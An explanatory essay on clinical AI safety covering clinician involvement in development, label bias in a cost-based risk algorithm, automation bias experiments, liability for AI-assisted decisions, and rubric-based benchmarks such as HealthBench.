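Developers may also need different people for the two roles. A professor of intensive care can say when a dose of vasopressor is dangerous, but the person reading the recommendation at night may be a junior doctor in her first month on the unit. If only the professor tests the screen, the developers won't learn whether the junior doctor understands it.

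Even early consultation can be a formality. Rambach and colleagues warn of tokenism, where people take part but have little influence, and note that developers can use feedback to justify decisions they have already made. Developers can check for this by asking which requirement changed because of something a clinician said.

### What a clinician can see at each stage

Clinicians may know that a proposed system would solve the wrong problem. Developers often offer hospitals software to spot deteriorating patients. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, point out that existing methods already identify many of these patients, but this does not always lead to more treatment. For example, an earlier alert would not help a nurse who recognised a sick patient at midnight but had to wait until three for a doctor.

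When developers prepare the data, a clinician can explain what the records mean. For example, a diagnosis code for a blood clot in the lung may mean only that a doctor ordered a scan to rule one out. An engineer who counts these codes as clots would include patients who never had one. Nine of the frameworks in Evans and colleagues' review give advice on preparing data, but none mentions clinicians at this stage.

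The developers choose the model's inputs when they build it. Two patients with an oxygen level of 95% look the same to an engineer, but a nurse would ask how much oxygen each is receiving. A patient who needs a high-flow mask to reach 95% is much sicker than one breathing ordinary air, and the model cannot distinguish them unless its inputs include the oxygen each patient is given.

Validation compares a program's answers with a reference standard, and clinicians know when the usual standard is unreliable. Suppose a program looks for broken wrists on X-rays, and its developer checks its answers against radiologists' reports of the first X-ray. A break in the scaphoid, a small bone at the base of the thumb, may not be visible to the radiologist until a second X-ray a week or two later. If the program detects the break on the first X-ray, the test counts its correct answer as a false alarm.

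At the software design stage, an engineer might set a treatment recommender to display vasopressor doses in micrograms per kilogram per minute. This looks right to the engineer and the prescribing doctor. But if the nurses set their pumps in millilitres per hour, they have to convert every recommendation, and an arithmetic slip could give a patient ten times the intended dose. Only one of the 32 frameworks, from the British health department, calls for clinical expertise at the design stage. It warns developers against adding clinical input on safety too late.

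### Questions for the vendor

Many hospitals buy finished systems, so their clinicians have no part in these stages, but they can still question the seller. Habli and colleagues imagine a company offering a deterioration alert to a hospital. The company has published good results and has regulatory approval, other hospitals already use the product, the sales team includes a clinician, and the first year is discounted. Habli and colleagues advise the hospital to replace three common questions.

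| Common question | Better question |
|---|---|
| How can AI substitute for people? | How can AI improve what people do? |
| How can we be confident that the AI is safe? | How can we be confident that its use is safe? |
| How can a human in the loop make the AI's decisions safe? | How can people and AI make decisions safely together? |

The first change can lead to a different product. Ambulance call handlers miss more than a quarter of cardiac arrests, and developers have built software to recognise them from the call. Habli and colleagues report that such software may be highly accurate on past calls but has not been shown to improve overall performance in practice. They suggest asking call handlers what makes these calls difficult. If the answer is slurred speech or a poor phone line, software that makes the caller easier to hear might help more, though they give no evidence that it would.

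The second question is about the setting as well as the product. Regulatory approval does not show that a system is safe as a particular ward will use it, and a system with good average results can still perform poorly for patients with several illnesses. The third question is about information that the clinician has and the software lacks. A doctor at the end of the bed can see that a patient is grey and sweating before this appears in the electronic record.

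All three are too general to put to a salesperson. For the deterioration alert, a nurse might ask how many of the flagged patients were already causing concern, and how often an alert led to a change in treatment. She might also ask for results from wards with as many nurses at night as hers. A company that has only accuracy figures cannot answer these questions. Challen and colleagues' questions for developers cover more of the technical side.

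### Disagreement between experts

Asking a clinician settles a requirement only if other competent clinicians would give roughly the same answer. They may disagree, as they did over the blood pressure thresholds for the AI Clinician. Rahimzadeh (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, reports on focus groups with 19 clinicians, developers, administrators and patient advocates at the Texas Medical Center in Houston. One clinician pointed out that a model gives only a likelihood, so staff have to decide what threshold to use, what to do when a patient reaches it, and "how much are we willing to be wrong".

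Specialists may answer these questions differently because each concentrates on a different part of the patient's health. Participants hoped that AI could resolve such disputes by presenting the evidence in a standard form. For example, a tool could compare how many patients had strokes within five years on each of two blood pressure drugs. That might satisfy a stroke specialist, but a geriatrician might care more about how many patients became dizzy and fell. Choosing which outcome the tool reports therefore favours one side of the dispute.

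Discussion helps when experts disagree about a fact, as it did for the eye specialists whose agreed labels reduced a model's errors. It cannot establish how many broken hips are acceptable to prevent a stroke. In such cases, a development team can record the range of thresholds experts proposed and test the system at the lowest and highest. If the results are similar, the disagreement may not matter much. If they differ greatly, the hospital should know that setting the threshold means choosing between those results.

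### Whose knowledge is missing?

Even when clinicians agree, each profession knows only part of the work. The doctor chooses a drug and its target effect. The pharmacist knows the drug forms crystals if it mixes with another drug in the same tube, and the nurse knows this patient has only one tube free. The patient may know that she stopped taking one of her tablets a month ago, although it is still on her medication list.

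Developers hear mostly from physicians. Of the 24 tools in the 2022 review, 15 were for physicians and four were for nurses. Rambach and colleagues found that physicians took part in nearly all their studies, nurses in many, and other professions only occasionally. Inviting everyone to the same meeting may not solve the problem. The 2022 reviewers' own research found that large meetings can prevent individuals from being heard, particularly when their supervisors are present. For example, a nurse may not want to explain in front of the head of department that staff silence an alarm he introduced.

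Patients have even less influence. Seven of the 24 design projects treated them as stakeholders, and participants in the Texas focus groups said that patients had a limited part in decisions about developing AI. Clinicians cannot simply speak for them. The groups disagreed about whether to tell patients when AI contributes to their care. Patient advocates generally wanted notification, while physicians worried about overwhelming patients and adding to their own workload. The groups had only 19 participants, too few to establish how common either view is, but a team that consulted only physicians would have missed the disagreement.

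### Cost as a stand-in for need

Clinical knowledge also enters a system through records of past care, which can carry bias even if every entry is correct. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that American health systems use to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This is the algorithm mentioned earlier, which used cost to estimate risk.

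The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that patients who cost more have greater needs. The full paper, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprinted in their university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, explains why this failed. The software did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination and lower trust in health care.

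A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that qualified patients for the programme automatically, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

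They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
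| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these labels. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that total cost would have passed a conventional statistical evaluation as a reliable measure. To find the fault, someone had to ask why care for two equally ill people might cost different amounts. A doctor or social worker in a poor neighbourhood could have suggested several reasons.

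Yet clinicians who used the scores did little to correct them. Doctors received information about patients above the 55th percentile and considered whom to enrol. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and according to the paper's test, the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have produced 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors were not solely responsible. Still, a model trained to predict the doctors' enrolment decisions instead of cost would probably have learned much the same bias.

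*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect past undertreatment. It also cautions that the study examined one algorithm at one medical centre, but the manufacturer confirmed the result in nearly 3.7 million patients across the country. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

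Statistical methods can help find a bad label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that used the records of 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of the same three outcomes. But the method could only compare outcomes that people had already proposed, so somebody first had to think of counting illnesses.

### Habit and statistics

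Clinicians can also agree on something that is wrong. For example, doctors in the AI Clinician's records gave large volumes of fluid to patients passing little urine, which may have been wrong. A panel of doctors with the same habit might approve a program that recommends the fluid and reject one that withholds it. Their agreement would show that the program follows current practice, but a clinical trial would be better evidence of whether the practice helps patients.

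Clinical experience alone does not equip people to judge a model's statistics either. Participants in Rahimzadeh's focus groups trusted OpenEvidence, a program that answers medical questions, because it cites sources and because they believed it does not invent information as other language models do. A citation makes an answer easier to check but doesn't guarantee that the source supports the answer. One clinician had tested the program more carefully by asking questions in her usual way and comparing the responses with her own ideas.

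Her approach is sensible, but a few questions reveal little about uncommon errors. Suppose a program gives a dangerous answer to 5% of questions. The probability that a clinician sees no dangerous answer in 20 independent questions is

0.95^20 = 0.36.

She would have about a one in three chance of finding nothing wrong. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, she would need about 300 safe answers in a row, because a program with a 1% rate would still pass that test about 5% of the time. The questions would also have to resemble those that staff ask in practice. Clinicians tend to test a program on subjects they know well but are more likely to rely on it for unfamiliar ones.

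A statistician could design a better test than a clinician but might not recognise a dangerous answer. The test therefore needs a clinician to decide which errors matter and a statistician to work out how many cases are needed to find them.

### Does involving clinicians make systems safer?

The British and American governments recommend involving practitioners throughout development, and the reasons are convincing. But neither Evans and colleagues nor the 2022 review cites a trial comparing the safety of systems built with and without clinicians. Evans and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to learn how clinical insight might make these systems more trustworthy. The benefits that Rambach and colleagues summarise are mainly design changes that could reduce harm, such as a better fit with clinical work and clearer on-screen explanations, rather than measured reductions in harm.

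Individual cases provide some evidence that this knowledge helps. Doctors helped explain the pneumonia model's asthma rule, and a better understanding of health care spending led to a fairer label for the cost algorithm. However, people publish such cases because the knowledge proved useful. They are less likely to report meetings that produced nothing useful, or cases where a clinician's mistaken advice made a system worse.

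Comparing existing systems, such as TREWS and Sepsis Watch, would not show how much difference consulting clinicians makes, because a team with the resources to work with nurses for two years probably also has better data and more time for testing.

Researchers could test part of the claim at modest cost. They could give the same infusion pump design to several groups of engineers and to several mixed groups of engineers, nurses, doctors and pharmacists, with the same number of hours for each group. Each group would list the hazards it found, and independent assessors would try to reproduce them with a simulated patient. If the mixed groups found more real hazards, that would be direct evidence for involving clinicians in hazard analysis. Showing that clinicians' involvement reduces harm to patients would take a much larger study, because the developers would also have to act on what the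 clinicians told them.

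## Can a supervising clinician catch the system's errors, and answer for them?

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to catch the errors that remain after design and testing. The software proposes a diagnosis or a dose, and a doctor or nurse reviews it before it affects the patient. If the patient is harmed, the same clinician has to explain why.

This arrangement works only if the reviewer has independent information, time, skill and the authority to disagree. Suppose a treatment recommender advises a junior doctor at night to reduce a patient's vasopressor because the blood pressure reading is high. The reading may be wrong, as it was for the pump whose sensor stayed put when the nurse raised the bed. The doctor and the software are then relying on the same false number, and she has no reason to object unless she checks the pressure another way, such as with an arm cuff. She needs a few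 minutes to do that and enough experience to suspect the reading. She also has to be free to refuse the advice, and she will probably refuse less often if every refusal means waking a consultant and filling in a form.

Researchers have studied skill more than the other three conditions. In a typical experiment, they knowingly give clinicians wrong advice and count how often the clinicians follow it.

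### Mammograms with a wrong suggestion

Radiologists grade mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS, which runs from no abnormality to almost certain cancer. The category helps determine whether a woman goes home, returns for another scan or has a biopsy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggested category was always correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. For 12 of the other 40, the researchers supplied a wrong category.

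| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of readers did almost equally well when the software's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the more experienced readers did much better, but even the most experienced graded fewer than half the mammograms correctly. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the software got right would not learn which of them could catch the software's errors.

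*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated. The readers also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the fall in accuracy combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of help from right ones, and the experiment cannot separate the two. A wrong grade also does not always mean a missed cancer.

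Also, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so results in practice could be better or worse. A system that erred once in 100 cases would put fewer patients at risk, but its users would have less reason to stay alert and might catch a smaller share of its errors.

Cancers that the software misses seem particularly hard for radiologists to catch. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the software wrongly indicated that some mammograms showed no cancer. The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at the cancers. A radiologist can examine and dismiss a harmless spot that the software marks, but she has to search the whole image to find a cancer it left unmarked.

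That may help explain why experience fully protected readers in a small study of brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a test in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the software had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as normal without the software and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times.

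In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, more experienced participants relied less on the software, but the researchers warn that such people may also ignore good advice. Participants who felt more confident in their AI-assisted decisions tended to rely on the software more, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that she has checked its output.

Wrong advice from people has a similar effect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made readers less accurate whichever label it had. Wrong advice from a colleague may therefore be as persuasive as wrong advice from software, but a colleague advises on far fewer patients.

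### Do explanations help?

One common proposal is to show the reviewer why the software reached its answer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. *The Hospitalist* reports that 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

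With a standard model and explanations, accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the clinicians' baseline. With a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. The explanations were images showing which areas had influenced the model, and some highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians could therefore see that the model was using bone density to diagnose a lung or heart problem, but many still followed it.

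Explanations may add little even when the software is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and an explanation, but the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, at low risk of bias, so better explanations might still help.

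### Unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

Reading cases on a screen leaves out most of a doctor's surroundings. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, researchers at Imperial College London built a mock intensive care room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a team member. They asked 38 intensive care doctors to treat six patients with sepsis. The doctors first chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, then saw a recommendation and could change their doses. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

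The researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of taking it from the AI Clinician, the reinforcement learning program for sepsis. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with far too much or too little of at least one treatment. The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe advice includes doctors who did not stop the dose and only asked for a senior opinion. Counting those cases as caught assumes a senior doctor would be available and would reject the advice.

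These results are much better than those for the mammograms, but unsafe advice would be rarer in practice than in the simulation. If 20 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 17 of the 20 and let three through. They would also stop about 284 of the 980 safe ones, so only one stop in 18 would prevent an unsafe dose. The other stops would not all be mistakes, since the doctors' own initial doses varied widely for the same patient. But a manager seeing those figures could easily conclude that the doctors were being obstructive and press them to accept more recommendations.

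Doctors would probably catch fewer of the system's errors in practice than they did in the simulation. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the share that doctors stopped. The doctors were under no time pressure, and the researchers told them beforehand that the system had not been tested on current patients, which may have made them more cautious.

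The study also tested, in a limited way, how authority affects doctors' decisions. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse, an actor following a script, tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had decided to stop the dose then let it go ahead. That is only two of 38, but the nurse had no power over them. A consultant who liked the system might have changed more minds.

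Eye-tracking glasses recorded usable data from nineteen of the doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports that they looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation, not to the four explanations beside it. The doctors did not look back at the chart or monitor more often. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but these ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at them. The group was too small to rule out a modest effect. Even so, a hospital can't find out whether its doctors use the explanations just by asking whether they like them.

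### Faulty advice from a language model

A language model can give a reasoned argument for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors could resist such an argument. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

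Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If those errors did no harm in the other three cases, first-choice accuracy in the cases with errors must have been about 62%, because 62% and 90.5% average to roughly 76%. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so accuracy in those cases was probably even lower among the doctors who read the errors.

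The training did not fully protect the doctors from the assistant's errors. The trial had no untrained group and no group working without AI, so it could not show whether the training helped, or whether doctors do worse with a faulty assistant than with none.

A 2026 trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, came closer to an answer. Software listened to each consultation and suggested diagnoses, which the doctor could see in some consultations but not in others. When the software was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestions gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who could not. The difference was not statistically significant. The 40% figure also shows that doctors and software often make the same mistake independently, so some of what looks like deference to the software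 in these experiments is due to the difficulty of the case.

Clinicians' reliance on AI advice varies a good deal between groups. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot in which most participants were nurses, clinicians reported less trust in the wrong recommendations yet accepted half of them. The researchers contrast this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on their own judgment. Specialists judging images in their own field may find it easier to disagree with the AI. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which physicians seldom noticed that the AI's advice had been deliberately made harmful.

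*AI Consilium* (2026) cites reviews in which doctors generally did better with language models than without them, though the results varied and many studies had a substantial risk of bias. It also describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

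Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic, concluding in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* that clinicians and AI together outperform either alone. Their narrative review did not formally pool results, and the trial evidence on language models only partly supports that conclusion. If a doctor with AI does no better than the AI alone, she must be overruling about as many of its right answers as its wrong ones, or overruling very few of either.

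Experiments with written cases usually give the doctor and the software the same text, but a doctor's advantage lies largely in what she can see and hear at the bedside. These experiments may therefore underestimate how well a doctor can supervise the software on a ward, provided she has time to visit the patient.

### How many recommendations can one doctor check?

In a hypothetical intensive care unit with 16 patients, a system gives new advice on each patient's fluids and vasopressors every four hours. The doctor on a 12-hour night shift receives 48 recommendations. The 19 doctors in the eye-tracking study took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient, so reviewing all 48 as thoroughly would take 259 minutes. Suppose that admissions, procedures and phone calls leave her 90 minutes for this work. Then

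share reviewed = minutes available / (recommendations × minutes per review) = 90 / (48 × 5.4) = 35%.

She can review about 17 recommendations properly. If she catches 83% of the unsafe ones, as in the simulation, and accepts the other 31 recommendations unread, she will catch 29% of all the unsafe recommendations that night. She could instead spend just under two minutes on each of the 48, but the simulation doesn't show how many errors she would catch at that speed.

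The 5.4 minutes is a rough estimate. It includes assessing an unfamiliar patient and answering the researchers' questions, so a doctor who knows her patients may be quicker. But a real patient can be more complicated than a mannequin and may take longer. A hospital can still use this calculation before buying a system to work out whether its staff could review the output. If it can't spare the 259 minutes, it should not count the doctor's review as a full safeguard.

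Time also affects how carefully people review, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer to the software more as its advice becomes harder to verify. A clinician can easily compare a suggested antibiotic with a guideline, but a risk of death predicted from 200 measurements is almost impossible to check by hand.

The hospital might reduce the doctor's workload by showing only advice that would change the current dose. But this would hide a dangerous kind of error, in which a patient's blood pressure has fallen and the system recommends keeping the same dose. A clinician would have to define which unchanged doses still need review. These could include doses for any patient whose pressure has fallen since the last recommendation.

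### Colonoscopy after three months with AI

A reviewer's skill can also change once she starts using the software. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such software at the end of 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of the 648 after it.

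The researchers suggested that regular use of AI had made the doctors less able to work without it. If so, patients would be worse off whenever the software was unavailable, and the doctors would be less likely to notice growths it failed to mark.

However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so heavier workloads could have lowered detection. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The doctors were experienced, so a loss of skill within three months would be surprisingly fast. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had become used to the software's help.

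A lapse of attention is as dangerous for patients as a loss of skill, but the remedies differ. A doctor who has lost skill needs practice without the software, whereas one who has become less attentive might need only a reminder that it is switched off. A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, with similar workloads, and then testing both groups without it. Until then, the Polish result does not prove that AI erodes doctors' skill, but it is a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring how well their doctors perform unaided.

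### Arrangements that help reviewers notice errors

One inexpensive measure is to have clinicians decide before they see the advice. Jia and colleagues built this step into their workflow for sepsis treatment, and the intensive care simulation used it too, which may be one reason the doctors there did so well. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment that supports the measure, but the participants were trainee teachers. It could plausibly work for doctors too, because they would have their own decision to compare with the advice. But a rushed doctor may enter any dose just to get to the next screen.

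Randomised evidence from doctors supports a warning that varies with each case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models with a red, amber or green signal. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

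The result is promising, but the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. Three other models could probably recognise many of them because they were unlikely to make the same mistakes. Naturally occurring errors may be harder to detect, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. All three might then approve a wrong answer, and a green light would make the doctor more likely to accept it. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the signal together, so it cannot show which one helped.

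For junior doctors, easy access to a senior colleague may matter more than anything on the screen. In the intensive care simulation, juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. Doctors asked more often after unsafe advice (57%) than after safe advice (36%). Second opinions would be a useful safeguard in a hospital where a consultant is available, though they move some of the work to the consultant.

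Any measure that makes clinicians more suspicious of the system can also lead them to reject correct advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, found that 10 of the 57 studies it reviewed described problems such as over-reliance, but it also found clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing an error, even when the system was performing within its expected limits. A good test of a warning therefore has to count both the wrong advice that clinicians catch and the correct advice they reject.

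### The clinician as a liability sink

If reviewers often miss errors, it may be unfair to hold them responsible for the result. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) warns that companies that simply add a clinician as the final check risk turning clinicians into "liability sinks". The term comes from the heat sink, which draws heat away from an electronic component. Similarly, a clinician could absorb liability that would otherwise fall on people whose earlier decisions contributed to the harm.

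For instance, a manufacturer chooses the training data, a hospital sets the threshold and decides how many doctors work at night, and then one of those doctors accepts a wrong recommendation. Her acceptance is the last human decision before the patient is injured and the easiest to find in the record. She could also be blamed for rejecting the advice. If the patient then died, a lawyer might ask why she ignored a system that her hospital had approved.

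The argument is based on simulated consultations in which practising clinicians used mock AI tools, built to six designs, while speaking to actors playing patients. The consultations were about whether a patient with diabetes should start insulin and whether to advise a pregnant woman to have a caesarean. The clinicians and actors agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. Their agreement is evidence of what people expect, which can affect how doctors behave, but it does not establish what a court would decide.

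The reply is that a clinician's personal responsibility protects patients, because she would have less reason to check the software if she could blame it. She is also the only person in the chain who has met the patient and owes him a duty of care. This view has some support. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch has said that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect the size of the bias.

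However, holding a doctor accountable can only make her try harder. She still would not have another 169 minutes in the night, or a blood pressure reading that does not come from the faulty sensor. Placing all the liability on her could also give the manufacturer less reason to fix the model and the hospital less reason to provide enough staff. She might protect herself by refusing to use the system, which is the "off-switch" in Lawton and colleagues' title.

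The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate the kinds of responsibility. Agyei distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. A doctor can owe her patient an explanation and answer to her professional regulator for careless work, while the hospital or manufacturer pays for harm she could not reasonably have prevented.

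### What the law provides

English law already partly separates compensating the patient from holding the doctor to account. A patient harmed in a National Health Service (NHS) hospital normally sues the NHS trust that employs the doctor, and a national indemnity scheme covers the damages. The doctor rarely pays, but the General Medical Council can restrict or remove her right to practise. To decide whether she was negligent, a court asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as she did and whether that practice stands up to logical analysis. As more doctors use AI, they could find it easier to defend following its advice and harder to defend ignoring it.

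A trust that pays damages can seek a contribution from the manufacturer, but only if the manufacturer is also liable to the patient. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it is unsettled whether software supplied on its own counts as a product under the Act.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one, provided the patient shows that a defect is likely. National law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals.

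The EU's AI Act addresses supervision directly, although its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to medical devices. Once they do, manufacturers will have to design systems that people can oversee effectively, and take account of automation bias. Hospitals will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This covers skill and authority, two of the four conditions for useful review, but the Act sets no minimum time for review.

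In the United States, state law governs most malpractice claims, and courts generally compare the doctor's conduct with that of a reasonably competent doctor in the same field. Patients can also sue manufacturers, though courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Federal law blocks many state claims about devices that passed the strictest federal approval, but generally not claims about devices that reached the market by a less demanding route, as most AI devices do. In many states, a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor need not warn the patient. A clear warning that the software can err might therefore shift responsibility towards the doctor, even if the hospital gives her no time to act on it.

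Courts have decided few cases about AI advice in any of these places, and Olawade and colleagues list liability for overriding such advice among the questions that still need attention.

### Sharing responsibility

Agyei proposes assigning responsibilities at every stage of a system's life, including monitoring, investigating incidents and compensating patients, and notes that existing law does not necessarily impose each of these duties. Lawton and colleagues put more weight on preserving clinicians' autonomy. They point out that software can draw attention to important information instead of recommending a treatment. The doctor then reaches her own conclusion, which gives her more control over the decision she has to defend.

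A hospital and a manufacturer could also divide liability by contract. In the intensive care unit with 48 recommendations a night, the manufacturer could accept liability for unsafe advice caused by a defect in the model. The hospital could accept liability for harm from the 31 recommendations the doctor had no time to review, since it set the staffing and chose to use the system. The doctor would answer for the 17 she did review, judged by what a competent colleague would have noticed in five minutes. To apply this division after an injury, the hospital would need a record of which recommendations she had opened and for how long. Doctors might reasonably ask who else could see that record.

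## How do clinicians judge whether a language model's advice is safe?

A sepsis alert either fires or doesn't, so researchers can calculate its sensitivity and specificity. A language model answers in paragraphs, which are harder to score. Suppose a doctor asks one how to treat a woman with a simple urinary tract infection. It recommends a urine test, the right antibiotic and an unnecessary scan, but doesn't mention that she should come back if she develops a fever. Researchers can't score that answer as simply correct or incorrect. Specificity also has no clear meaning for such an answer, because calculating it would require counting all the wrong things the model did not recommend.

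Clinicians write a rubric in advance, which lists what a good answer to each question should and should not contain. In some tests, they also rate how much harm each mistake could do. Wrongly recommending a scan is an error of commission, and leaving out necessary advice about fever is an error of omission.

### HealthBench and its successors

The best-known rubric test is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points and that a grader marks it as met or not met. The grader is usually another language model, GPT-4.1. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports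 that GPT-4.1's marks matched doctors' marks about as well as doctors' marks matched one another.

An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum available. In a hypothetical rubric, an answer earns 8 points for the likely diagnosis, 7 for the right tests and 5 for saying when to seek urgent help, and loses 8 for recommending a drug to which the patient is allergic. An answer that does all four scores (8 + 7 + 5 − 8) / 20 = 60%, even though the drug could kill the patient. That is higher than the 8 / 20 = 40% scored by an answer that gives only the diagnosis and a safe drug.

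Some newer tests limit this kind of compensation. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, in which a program works through 100 cases in a simulated electronic record and passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. The cases have 670 checkpoints in total, an average of 6.7 each. A program that independently passed each checkpoint 95% of the time would have about a 71% chance of passing a case with the average number of checkpoints (0.95^6.7).

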